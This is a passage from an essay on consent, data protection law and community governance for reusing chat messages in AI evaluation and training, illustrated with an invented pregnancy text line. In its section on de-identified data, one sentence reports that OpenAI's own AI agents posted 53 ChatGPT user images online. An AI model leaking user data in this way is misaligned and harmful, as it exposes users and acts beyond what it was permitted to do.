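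### Refusing when there is no other doctor

Suppose a user lives four hours from the nearest clinic and would have to go without advice if she refused the service. Her lack of alternatives does not show that anyone has coerced her. On the usual account, which the Belmont commission shared, coercion requires a threat to make someone worse off unless she complies, whereas a free advice line gives her an option she did not have before. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that a patient who must have an operation or die also has no acceptable alternative, yet surgeons are right to treat her consent as valid.

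The philosopher Serena Olsaretti disagrees, arguing that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. Wertheimer's surgical patient looks like a counterexample, but one can reply that the operation is justified mainly because the patient needs it. A company that wants a user's messages for its own product can't make the same defence.

Both views leave room for a simpler objection to the terms of the offer. The company needs a user's message to answer her question, but it doesn't need to sell a model trained on that message. If it answers her only on the condition that she allows the training, it is using her lack of alternatives to get something the service doesn't need, and she has no real power to refuse that part. The remedy is to make the two requests separately. When Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, existing users had to choose a training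 setting to continue using Claude, but they could choose no and keep the service, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). By contrast, a Gemini user who refuses by turning off Keep Activity loses her saved history and some connected apps.

The ministry's involvement matters because the state may owe pregnant women basic care. If it does, "agree or get no advice" threatens to take away something that is already theirs, which is coercion even on the narrow account. From a private company that owed them nothing, the same words would be an offer, perhaps an exploitative one. Whether free access could be a fair return for the data is a separate question, because a person can freely accept an unfair deal.

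Some operators might not be able to afford to run the service without income from reuse. They should say so and show their costs. The claim would be easy to check at about $2.50 a mother.

### Specific, broad and dynamic consent

Specific consent covers a named use, such as checking this year whether the line catches emergencies. It gives the woman the most control, but the company must ask her again before every new test, and it may not be able to reach her if her number has changed.

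Under broad consent, a user agrees to a range of later uses, and a committee usually reviews each one on her behalf. Since 2019 the US Common Rule has allowed broad consent for storing identifiable records and using them in later research. This spares her repeated requests, but its value depends on the committee and on the limits placed on later use. A term like "any use that improves our services" sets almost no limit, since it covers almost everything a company does.

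Dynamic consent, which Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2015) proposed for medical research networks, lets participants use a website or phone to see new uses of their data and change their choices over the years. A text-message service can already reach its users by phone, but families often share phones, a problem that European patient portals rarely face. A message asking about "your pregnancy questions" might reveal to a husband or mother-in-law something the woman had kept to herself.

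The right kind of consent depends on how the data will be used. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a "scope problem" in training generative models. A voice actor who agrees to audiobook narration may find that the resulting model can make the same voice endorse a politician. Nobody can list every output in advance, so the actor can't be told about them all. The uses of a test item are much more predictable. It is used to score each new model, and the main unknowns are who else might obtain it and what kind of product they would be testing.

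Broad consent is a reasonable fit for evaluation if it has firm limits, such as use only for health services, no publication of the text, and review by a committee that includes mothers who have used the line. Training a model for sale should require separate consent. Otherwise, many women who would gladly help improve the line will either refuse everything or agree to something they dislike.

### Why a test item is easier to take back than a training example

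If a woman withdraws, the company can delete her message from the test set. Removing one item in 5,000 shifts a model's score by at most about 0.02 percentage points, so earlier results stay comparable. To find her message without storing her phone number, the company can store a code computed from the number with a secret key. When she texts STOP, the software computes the code again and deletes everything stored under it. Destroying every link to the sender would protect her privacy better, but the company could then no longer honour a withdrawal. In either case, it cannot recall copies that other developers have already downloaded.

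Training is different because of the way a model learns. In simplified form, the developer adjusts the model after each example:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇ℓ(w(t); x(t))

Each training step uses one example to adjust the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that reduces its prediction error on that example fastest. Suppose a woman's message was example 1,000. Subtracting the adjustment from that step would not remove her message's influence, because every later step built on the parameters it had changed. The sure way to remove it is to return to a copy of the model saved before her message and train again without it.

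The invented company could promise to leave withdrawn messages out of each new version of its model at relatively low cost. It starts from an existing general model and adjusts it on 300,000 messages, so it can go back to that starting model and repeat the adjustment for a small fraction of what the starting model cost to build. Retraining would cost far more for a developer that mixes chats into the training of a very large model from the start.

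Researchers have looked for ways to make a model forget particular data without retraining it from scratch, which they call machine unlearning. Maini and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, taught models facts about 200 invented authors and then tried to remove some of those facts, but none of the standard methods worked well. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models kept on average 21% of the material they were supposed to have forgotten, and 83% after being compressed to use less memory, as developers routinely do. A single text message probably leaves a much fainter trace than facts taught on purpose, but the operator still cannot honestly tell its sender that the trace is gone.

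If a Claude user turns off the training setting, Anthropic will not use the user's old or new chats for future training, but it does not remove them from models already trained or from training runs under way. OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations.

### The argument that consent is required

Defenders of a consent requirement can put their case in four premises.

1. A person who confides something in order to get help keeps a say over other uses of it.
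2. Testing or training a product is another use.
3. Anyone who wants to make another use of it needs her permission, unless a weightier reason overrides her say.
4. Permission counts only if it meets the conditions above.

A woman who tells an AI system about her body may object if the operator reuses what she said, just as most people think a patient may object if her doctor turns her confidences into a product. The operator therefore needs valid consent, or a weightier reason, before it reuses her messages. Her chat logs are not simply the operator's business records, like a shop's receipts, because they contain what she confided.

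For some uses, the second premise is weaker than it looks. Noora Health's clinicians found that their software had missed a dangerous blood-pressure reading, and they widened its rule. They were arguably still doing what the sender had asked, which was to run a service that gives good answers. The premise is strongest when the company sells the improved model abroad.

Clicking to accept terms is weak evidence of consent. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms included giving up a first-born child as payment, and 98% failed to notice that clause. The most common objection to requiring consent is that clicks mean nothing, so a requirement would only add another box to tick. The study is a good reason not to rely on tick-boxes, but operators can ask in other ways. If a click conveys no permission, an operator that relies on one has no permission.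 The Gambian trial suggests that a spoken explanation can work considerably better, although its scores also suggest that operators shouldn't rely on consent alone.

De-identified data can still cause harm, contrary to a second objection. Text can contain clues to a person's identity after names are deleted, and stored data can leak. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, though it would not say whether any showed real people. Even perfect de-identification would not prevent every harm, because some uses take something other than identity, such as a user's ideas, which removing names does not protect. In the same month, Notebookcheck reported on two researchers who had used OpenAI's products while working on a mathematical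 proof. OpenAI said that nobody there had seen their work, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped to improve its models.

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein offers a purer example of how someone can wrong you without harming anything. A stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets and leaves no trace. The example shows that harmlessness is not a complete defence, though a nurse who rereads one anonymous message to check a rule has done something much milder.

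The last objection is cost, which is weak as a financial argument. Even at two cents a text, sending two extra messages to each of 200,000 women would cost $8,000, compared with half a million dollars for the service. The serious problem is that women who decline may differ from those who agree. Junghans and colleagues (2005) randomised 510 British patients with angina to an opt-in or an opt-out invitation to a study. The opt-in invitation recruited 38% and the opt-out 50%, and the patients who had opted in were healthier. If women with dangerous pregnancies are likewise less inclined to answer a consent question, the test set will lack the messages that a triage system must not miss, and the system's score will be too high.

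An operator can reduce this problem by asking again, or by counting how many women at each level of risk declined, but can't remove it. The objection that requiring opt-in consent makes the data worse is therefore a serious one for evaluation, where the data is valuable only if it is representative. The objection carries little weight for commercial training, because a company that gets 200,000 messages instead of 300,000 will probably still have a good model.

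### Three services that went ahead

Crisis Text Line is an American charity that counsels people in distress by text message. In 2018 it set up a company, Loris.ai, to sell customer-service software, took a stake in it, and gave it de-identified conversations to learn from. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. The charity argued that it had removed identifying details and that texters had accepted its terms, which they received as a link to a disclosure of roughly 50 paragraphs. Within three days of the report, the charity stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete what it had. Loris replied that it had not accessed the data since early 2020.

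Someone who is considering suicide will not read 50 paragraphs of terms, so the texters did not understand what they were agreeing to. But people seem to have been angrier about what Loris used the conversations for. The charity also used past conversations to train software that moved the texters at highest risk to the front of the queue, and that drew far less protest, although the same terms covered both uses. Deleting the conversations could not undo what Loris had already learned from them.

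Koko runs an online service where people send one another short messages of emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced that it had helped about 4,000 people with messages that OpenAI's GPT-3 drafted and human supporters could edit or reject. Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages higher than ones people wrote alone, but that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty" once people learned that a machine had helped. Koko had already dropped the feature when he announced this. After an outcry over experimenting on distressed people, Morris said his announcement had been misread and that users knew about the feature while it was live.

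If the recipients did know, the fault lay mainly in the announcement, but if they didn't, they had no chance to refuse. Either way, disclosure can conflict with measurement, because telling people that a machine wrote a message may change the reaction the test is meant to measure. The trial at Penda Health dealt with this by telling every patient about the AI tool but not whether their own clinician had it. People can agree to not knowing something, provided they are told that it is being withheld.

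Be My Eyes connects blind people by video with sighted volunteers, who help with tasks such as reading a label or finding a dropped key. In November 2024 it announced that it would supply video data to Microsoft for training AI, saying it would first remove personal information and that users could opt out. The reaction was much quieter than the one to Loris, most likely because blind people stood to gain. Massiceti and colleagues (2024) had found that CLIP, a widely used image-recognition model, was 15 percentage points less accurate on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people than on images from the web, partly because of poor lighting and unfamiliar objects such as Braille devices.

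An opt-out still puts the work on the user. Disclosure is also harder when the user is blind, because she cannot look back through a recording to see whether the camera caught a bank statement on the table or a child in the doorway. She can judge what she would be sharing only if someone describes it to her.

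## What data protection law allows without consent

Valid consent is hard to obtain, and an operator can often use people's messages lawfully without it. Data protection law governs personal data, which is data about an identifiable person, and consent is one of several legal grounds for using it. Many countries have modelled their laws on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. The GDPR covers what a company's EU office does with personal data even when the people live elsewhere. If the company behind the invented text-message service were based in Lisbon, the GDPR would protect the service's 200,000 pregnant users, although none of them had ever been to Europe.

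### Purpose limitation and the balancing test

An organisation must tell people why it is collecting their data, and it may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. This rule is called purpose limitation. A new purpose can be compatible without being identical to the original. To decide, the organisation has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, how it obtained the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards are in place. Unlike building a general model for sale, rereading a woman's message to check whether she got the right advice is close to her reason for sending it.

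The GDPR presumes that reusing personal data for scientific research is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, provided that the organisation has suitable safeguards. An operator may therefore prefer to call its work research under data protection law, even though calling it quality improvement can help it avoid review by an ethics committee.

The organisation also needs a legal ground. The GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, protecting someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interests. Companies that train AI on user data often rely on the last. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how it applies to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must pass three steps:

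1. It has an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. It needs the personal data to pursue that interest, because no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own. This depends on how sensitive the data are, what could go wrong, and whether people could reasonably expect the use. Benefits to them, such as better access to health care, count in the company's favour.

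The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. They include explicit consent, care by professionals bound to secrecy, data that the person has "manifestly made public", and public health or research work that a law provides for. Nearly everything a woman writes to a pregnancy line is health data, so the company in Lisbon needs one of these exceptions as well as a legal ground.

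### The pregnancy line, use by use

Answering a woman's question passes all three steps easily, since she asked it and nobody can answer without reading it. The health care exception fits a line staffed by nurses, like Noora Health's, better than an assistant with no clinician involved.

Monitoring for faults and harm also passes the legitimate interests test. The company has a real interest in catching missed emergencies, its staff have to see actual messages to do so, and most women would expect someone to check. The health care exception extends to managing health services, so it probably covers this monitoring too.

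Evaluation is more difficult. The company could test on artificial messages, which the MomConnect researchers in South Africa used for training, but it would still need some real ones to check whether the artificial ones were realistic. Using 5,000 messages out of 3 million also respects the rule that an organisation should use no more data than it needs. The balance favours the company while it is testing this service, but shifts against it once it uses the same messages to test every model it builds, because the EDPB distinguishes uses that affect only the user's own service from uses that change a product for all customers. Patients' expectations also counted against the Royal Free hospitals under an earlier British law.

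Training on 300,000 messages to sell a better model probably fails at the third step, the balancing test. A commercial interest can be legitimate, and the company may be able to show that artificial text would not be good enough. But the messages are intimate, the women had few alternatives, and the company cannot simply remove a message from a trained model. Even if the training passed the balancing test, the company would still need an exception for health data. Apart from explicit consent, the only plausible exception is research, which is a poor fit for a product for sale.

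Publishing the findings raises little difficulty, because a statement that the assistant missed 4% of emergencies is not about any particular person. Publishing the messages is the hardest use to justify, because anyone could download them, the company could not retrieve the copies, and it could publish artificial messages instead, which would be less intrusive.

### Meta's posts and the European rulings

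Europe's leading dispute over training on user data concerns Meta. In March 2024 the company told Ireland's regulator, which supervises it for the whole EU, that it planned to train its models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. After the regulator raised concerns, Meta paused the plan in June, and the regulator asked the EDPB for the opinion that set out the test above.

The EDPB neither approved nor banned such training. It held that mentioning a use in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that users can expect it. It also noted that in 2023 the EU's highest court found it "doubtful" that Meta's interest in improving its products could justify its large-scale use of personal data. But the EDPB also listed measures that could tip the balance towards a company, such as waiting between collecting data and training on them, or letting users opt out without giving a reason.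 The GDPR's right to object is weaker, because a person must point to their particular situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

Meta adopted several such measures. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (21 May 2025) lists notices to all users, an easier objection form, a longer notice period and the removal of identifying details. The regulator let the training go ahead and required a report on the safeguards by October.

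Two days later the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request for an emergency injunction. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *OLG Köln zu Training von Meta-KI-Modellen mit Nutzerdaten* (2025), the court's reasons followed the three steps. It found that Meta had a real interest, had credibly shown that artificial data would not work as well, used only posts that were already public, and let people object before training began. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges treated users as having made their own health information public if they wrote about it in a public post.

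This was an emergency ruling, for which judges examine the facts only briefly. Lawyers disagree about how sound it was. Freshfields (2025), another law firm, finds it convincing. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, objects that the court accepted legitimate interests as a basis for using sensitive data, which the GDPR does not allow. She adds that the judges assumed people's exchanges with Meta's AI were public, while Meta's objection form implies that it trains on private ones too. A second German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, rejected another request in August 2025 for lack of urgency, so it did not settle the matter either.

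The Cologne ruling gives a pregnancy line little support. Its messages are private, so it can't use the exception that the court relied on for health data. However, the judges remarked that a company may need to explain less when training improves the product that people are already using. That supports using the line's mistakes to improve it, but not selling a model abroad.

### The EU's proposed change

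In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to ease these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One article would state that companies may develop and run AI on the ground of legitimate interests. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that member states still opposed the article in April 2026. But on 21 October the Council, which represents them, agreed a position that includes a version of it.

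The Council's text, as described in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), keeps the right to object for all AI uses. It allows health data to remain in training data only incidentally, and a company that finds them must delete them or, if it can't, keep them out of the model's answers. This exception doesn't cover a company that sets out to collect health messages, so the pregnancy line would still need a different exception.

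The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the proposed article would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. That is probably too strong, because the article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interests, which requires a balancing test. But noyb is right that the safeguards in the article would apply anyway. The article's main effect would be to strengthen companies' position at the first step of the legitimate interests assessment, where they rarely lose.

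None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that Parliament plans to settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart.

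### India: a closed list instead of a balancing test

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not include legitimate interests as a ground for processing personal data. A company needs consent unless its purpose is on a short list of "legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies, legal duties and certain state benefits. The most important of these for a chatbot covers data that a person volunteers for a particular purpose, as long as she has not objected. A woman who texts a question about her blood pressure has volunteered this information to get an answer, so the operator can use it to reply without asking for her consent.

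Training a model for sale on her message is a separate purpose. Dahiya (2025), in *Legal Implications Of Training AI Platforms Through User Data In India*, argues that it may need fresh consent and that clauses about using data to "improve services" are increasingly open to challenge. Two of the Act's examples are close to the invented service. In one, a patient agrees to let a telemedicine app treat her and access her phone contacts, but her consent is valid only for the treatment because the app does not need her contacts for it. In the other, a pregnant woman signs up for a government maternity benefit, and the government may use her data to check whether she qualifies for other benefits. The ministry therefore has more freedom to reuse data than the company it hires.

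The Act also exempts research and statistics that follow prescribed standards and do not lead to decisions about particular people. No court has settled whether training a commercial model counts as research. If it does, much of the consent requirement would not apply to AI developers.

Most of the Act was not yet in force in December 2026. The government published the rules in November 2025 with a staggered timetable:

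- The Data Protection Board of India, which will hear complaints, could be set up at once.
- Firms that manage people's consents for them could register from November 2026.
- The duties on notice, consent and security, along with the list of legitimate uses, start in May 2027.

Until May 2027, companies in India work under rules from 2011, which require written consent for medical information. From then on, a request for consent must come with a notice that people can understand without reading any other document. The notice must itemise the data, state the purpose and explain how to withdraw consent, and people must be able to read it in English or any of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. This helps people who read only Odia or Santali, but it does less for people who cannot read, because the rules do not require a spoken notice.

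### Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil

The laws of these three countries are closer to the European model, but they differ in ways that matter for a health chatbot.

| Law | Legitimate interests as a ground | Health data | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | Yes | Prohibited without a listed exception | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| India, 2023 Act | No | No special category | 2.5 billion rupees |
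| Kenya, 2019 Act | Yes | Only under a health provider or someone bound to secrecy | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower |
| Nigeria, 2023 Act | Yes | Prohibited without a listed exception | For major operators, 10 million naira or 2% of revenue, whichever is higher |
| Brazil, 2018 law | Yes | Legitimate interests not enough | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per breach |

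Unlike the GDPR, Kenya's Act requires anyone who uses personal data for commercial purposes to get the person's express consent, unless another law authorises the use and the person knew of it when she gave the data. Regulations from 2021 define commercial purposes broadly enough to include advancing a company's economic interests, so training a model for sale on identifiable messages from Kenyan mothers would very likely need their consent.

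Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, offered Kenyans cryptocurrency in exchange for scans of their eyes. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the scans, partly because the payment had induced people to consent. The ruling makes it legally risky to buy data from poor users with cash, and possibly to make a free service conditional on reuse of their data.

Under Nigeria's Act, an organisation cannot rely on legitimate interests to use a person's data in a way that person would not reasonably expect. HelpMum, the Nigerian charity that trained models on mothers' chatbot logs, would therefore have had to consider what the mothers expected, unless deleting the identifying columns had made the logs anonymous. Nigeria's largest privacy penalty was the $220 million fine that its consumer protection regulator imposed on Meta in July 2024, in part for treating Nigerian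 users worse than people in countries with similar laws. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025.

Brazil's regulator acted faster than Europe's. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais for noncompliance. It found that Meta had probably relied on the wrong legal ground, informed people poorly, made objecting too hard and failed to protect children's data. Meta switched off some of its AI features in Brazil. The regulator lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and temporarily exclude minors' data.

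Brazil thus settled on notices and an opt-out, roughly as Ireland did a year later. Strict enforcement can also deprive users of a service. Brazilians lost little when an AI sticker generator was unavailable for a few weeks, but women would lose more if a pregnancy line were suspended.

### How far the laws reach in practice

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* reports that 73% of developing countries have data protection laws, compared with 98% of advanced economies, and that developing countries rarely enforce theirs. *Why Data Protection Matters for Development*, published earlier by the Center for Global Development, found weak enforcement and regulators without independence in many countries with such laws. Kenya's maximum fine, under $40,000, would be minor for a large AI company. The cases above from Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil all involved prominent foreign firms. There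 seems to be no ruling yet on a health chatbot run by a charity or a ministry, although many underserved people use AI through such services.

The laws themselves have two gaps that better enforcement would not fill. One is that they protect individuals but not groups. Suppose the company finds in its 3 million messages that women in one district often take a certain herb to bring on labour, and publishes this without naming anyone. Local newspapers shame the district, and an insurer raises its prices there. This harms even women who never texted the line, and none of the women affected has a claim, because the finding is not about an identifiable person. Consumer organisations can sometimes sue, as one did in Cologne, but they do so to enforce individuals' rights. In 2020 an expert committee appointed by India's government proposed giving communities rights over data that identify nobody,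 but Parliament has not passed such a law.

The other gap is anonymisation, because these laws stop applying to data once nobody can reasonably link it to a person. The EDPB accepts that a trained model can be anonymous if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. In its view, even if a company trained a model unlawfully, the GDPR does not apply to running the model if the company has since anonymised it and can show that running it involves no personal data. Regulators can still punish the company for the original training.

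The Council's Omnibus text would widen the gap by not counting coded data as personal when the third party holding it cannot identify the people behind the codes. Another developer could then buy the pregnancy line's 5,000 test messages, without the key that identifies the senders, and owe the women nothing under data protection law.

None of these laws requires an operator to share what it earns, even from data that still identify the sender. Dahiya notes that Indian law mandates no compensation for training data, and the other laws likewise offer money only for harm. But while the operator can link data to the sender, it can inform her and she can object. Anonymisation, which the law encourages, ends both possibilities. An operator that destroys every link no longer knows whom to tell about the results or invite to share in them, though it can still do something for their district.

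## Whether a community must also agree

Better individual consent would not have protected the district where messages to the pregnancy line revealed the use of a herb to bring on labour. Even if every woman who sent those messages had understood the request and freely agreed to it, her neighbours would still have suffered. Indigenous organisations and some researchers therefore argue for community consent as well as individual consent. Community consent is permission that a group gives through its own institutions.

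### What one person cannot decide alone

A woman who asks the pregnancy line whether her husband's HIV could infect the baby discloses his diagnosis. If she mentions that her sister has lost two pregnancies, she discloses her sister's history, though neither relative has agreed to this. Genetic data can expose even more people, since a blood sample reveals something about every close relative of the donor.

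A single refusal also changes very little, which is one reason *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond individual consent. If 1,000 women refuse to let the company behind the invented service train on their messages, it loses roughly 1,500 of its 300,000 messages, and the model still learns the same language. Each woman can withhold her own messages, but she can't decide whether a company abroad should own a model of her language.

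Harm to a group doesn't by itself show that the group should have a veto. A memoir can embarrass a whole village, yet most people think the writer needs nobody's permission. Defenders of community consent have to show either that the harm is much more serious than embarrassment or that the group has a standing that a village lacks. They often cite the Havasupai case, where both may be true.

### The Havasupai and Arizona State University

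The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, have a very high rate of diabetes. From 1990, members gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, hoping for genetic clues to the disease, according to a New York Times report on the law blog Turtle Talk (*NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement*, 2010). Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors. The university's own Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes all three subjects as highly taboo in Havasupai culture.

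Members found out in 2003. The tribe banished the university's employees from its reservation and sued in 2004, according to Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities*. Therese Markow, the geneticist who had collected the samples, denied any wrongdoing. Donors had signed a broad consent to research into the causes of behavioural and medical disorders, though they thought they were helping with diabetes. The wording could cover schizophrenia research, but it hardly covers research into where their ancestors came from.

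The two sides settled in April 2010. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a formal apology, the return of the blood samples, scholarships for members, and a joint search for outside money to build a clinic and a high school. The 41 members who had sued shared $700,000, or about $17,000 each, according to Mello and Wolf's *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (2010). Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether the tribe had rights beyond those of the donors.

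The tribe had a separate complaint about a student's thesis. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* describes how the thesis used the blood to argue that the Havasupai's ancestors had come from Asia across the Bering Strait. The Havasupai teach that they originated in the canyon, and their claim to be its guardians rests on that teaching. Even if every donor had agreed to the thesis, it would have affected members who gave no blood as much as those who did.

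No community should be able to veto a conclusion that is probably true, and the thesis followed the standard scientific account of how people reached the Americas. Community consent doesn't require such a veto, only that a community can refuse the use of material its members supplied. A scientist with other data remains free to publish the same conclusion. On the pregnancy line, a community could stop the company from searching women's messages for local remedies, but not a pharmacologist from writing about the herb.

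### What Indigenous peoples claim over their data

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge. First Nations in Canada set out an early version in the 1990s as the principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Advocates now base the claim mainly on the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Article 31 recognises a right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including medicines, oral traditions and human genetic resources. The article does not mention digital data, so the claim depends on interpreting it to include such data.

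The Declaration also sets a standard of free, prior and informed consent, which means that a people agrees without pressure, before the activity begins, with enough information to judge it, and through representatives it has chosen. Under the Declaration, states must consult in good faith to obtain this consent before they adopt measures that affect an Indigenous people or approve projects such as mines on its land. Governments tend to read this as a duty to seek agreement, while many Indigenous leaders read it as a power to refuse. Under the governments' reading, a company that consulted a people's council and was turned down could still go ahead.

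The Declaration is not a treaty, and it addresses states rather than companies. National law often adds little protection. The Māori demographer Tahu Kukutai notes that New Zealand's Privacy Act recognises no collective right to privacy, and concludes that Māori communities may themselves be the best defence against misuse (Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*).

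### The CARE principles, applied to chat logs

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) is the best-known attempt to turn the claim into guidance. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Indigenous and allied researchers drafted the principles at a 2018 workshop in Botswana, in response to an open-data movement that wanted scientists to share as much data as possible.

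Suppose the women who text the pregnancy line belong to one Indigenous people with an elected council. The table gives one reading of what each sub-principle would require of the company that holds their messages.

| Sub-principle | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| C1, inclusive development and innovation | Help the people's own developers to reuse the data and build tools |
| C2, improved governance and citizen engagement | Tell the council how well the line works, such as how many emergencies it missed |
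| C3, equitable outcomes | Return a fair part of the value that the messages create |
| A1, recognising rights and interests | Obtain consent from each woman and from the council before it collects or uses messages |
| A2, data for governance | Give the council the figures it needs to plan its own services |
| A3, governance of data | Follow the council's rules on storage and on who else may have the test set |
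| R1, positive relationships | Stay in contact with the council and drop uses that the people find degrading |
| R2, expanding capability and capacity | Train local people to label, manage and secure the data |
| R3, Indigenous languages and worldviews | Pay speakers to write test questions instead of translating English ones |
| E1, minimising harm and maximising benefit | Let the people judge what counts as harm, including harm from findings about the herb |
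| E2, justice | Give the people's representatives seats on the board that reviews new uses |
| E3, future use | Record the messages' origin, purpose and consent terms on every copy |

The company would therefore need consent from both the woman and the council, because A1 covers individual and collective consent. Her consent would cover what she herself confided, while the council would decide whether anyone may pool such confidences into a test set or a commercial model.

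Reporting back could endanger the woman's privacy, since her mother-in-law might sit on the council. The council needs district totals rather than messages. Kukutai describes how Māori tribes used similar data during the COVID-19 pandemic, relying on vaccination rates for small neighbourhoods to decide where to send their outreach teams. Even totals can expose someone if a village has only two pregnant women, so the company would have to withhold the smallest counts.

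The CARE principles give the council authority but include no procedure for disputes and no penalty for a company that ignores a refusal. *CARE Directs Us Home*, a 2025 communiqué from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, describes the principles as a minimum standard and gives priority to a people's own rules where they exist. It also calls on organisations to apply CARE to data they already hold. A company that had already trained its model could still ask the council about the test set and future versions, but it would no longer be asking for prior consent, and it could not remove the messages from the trained model.

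In November 2025 the engineering body IEEE published a technical counterpart to sub-principle E3, a recommended practice (2890-2025) for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, meaning where the data came from and how people have used them since (IEEE, 2025). It covers AI systems and holds the humans in charge responsible for how those systems handle data, according to *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard* (Baker, 2025). It also covers historical collections, and the scholars who led the work call it only a first step (Native Nations Institute, *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process*, 2025). Like other IEEE recommended practices, it is voluntary.

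Provenance records are useful for interaction data because they remain after names are removed. A developer that buys the 5,000 test messages can't contact the women, but it can read a note that the messages came from a particular people, whose council allowed testing of maternal health tools and nothing else. A careless journalist could use the same note to identify which people the herb story is about. The company should attach the note to data it shares under contract and be cautious about attaching it to published findings.

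### How Te Hiku Media governs Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a charity in the far north of New Zealand collectively owned by five Māori tribes, is a practical example of community control over AI data. It started as a radio station in 1990 and accumulated recordings of native speakers, and a 2013 meeting of elders and other speakers led it to pursue digital innovation, according to its own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022). Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so the charity trained software to recognise spoken Māori. The software reaches 92% accuracy in Māori and 82% in bilingual speech (*Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026)).

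Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its kaitiakitanga licence, named for the Māori word for guardianship, requires that any benefit flow back to the source of the data. It does not release the data openly because it believes most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology and that outsiders would gain instead. Anyone who wants to connect software to its speech tools must sign a binding agreement not to use them for surveillance, tracking or mining Māori data.

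Te Hiku also collects interaction data. Its pronunciation app, Rongo, records learners speaking, and the app's *Kitiakitanga License* lets the charity use what they share to improve its services and models. A commercial chatbot company could have the same clause, but Te Hiku limits the uses to those that fit its values and the revival of the language, and the tribes that own the charity can hold it to that promise.

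Community control has changed the technology as well. Te Hiku's engineers score each new version of the software by its word error rate, the share of words it gets wrong, and language specialists then read the transcripts. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that improved the error rate but no longer coped with the accent of the Far North, where speakers pronounce "wh" as "h". It wrote *whakamua*, meaning "forward", as the meaningless *haka mua*. The specialists held it back. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had caused the fault, and fixed it with about 90 hours of speech from around New Zealand and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that mixed the two languages. The corrected version also had a lower error rate.

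Two or three specialists made that decision without a community vote, but they answered to the tribes and could stop a release for reasons the score did not capture. In the invented service, the equivalent would be a panel of midwives and mothers who could block a new model that scored better overall but misread one district's dialect.

The approach has limits. Te Hiku controls only the data it holds, and OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on web audio that included some Māori without asking any tribe. Te Hiku also had a 30-year archive and government research funding, which few communities can match. Still, others are trying similar approaches. In 2026, the New Zealand researcher behind a synthetic Māori voice was in talks to make three tribes its guardians instead of releasing it publicly. Data licences for some African languages also set terms on reuse.

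### Do other underserved groups have the same claim?

Most people whom AI providers call underserved have no governing body like a tribal council. But the UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* page describes the principles as relevant to any research with marginalised groups, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance has noted interest in using them outside Indigenous contexts. Whether the principles apply to non-Indigenous groups depends on the reasons given for them.

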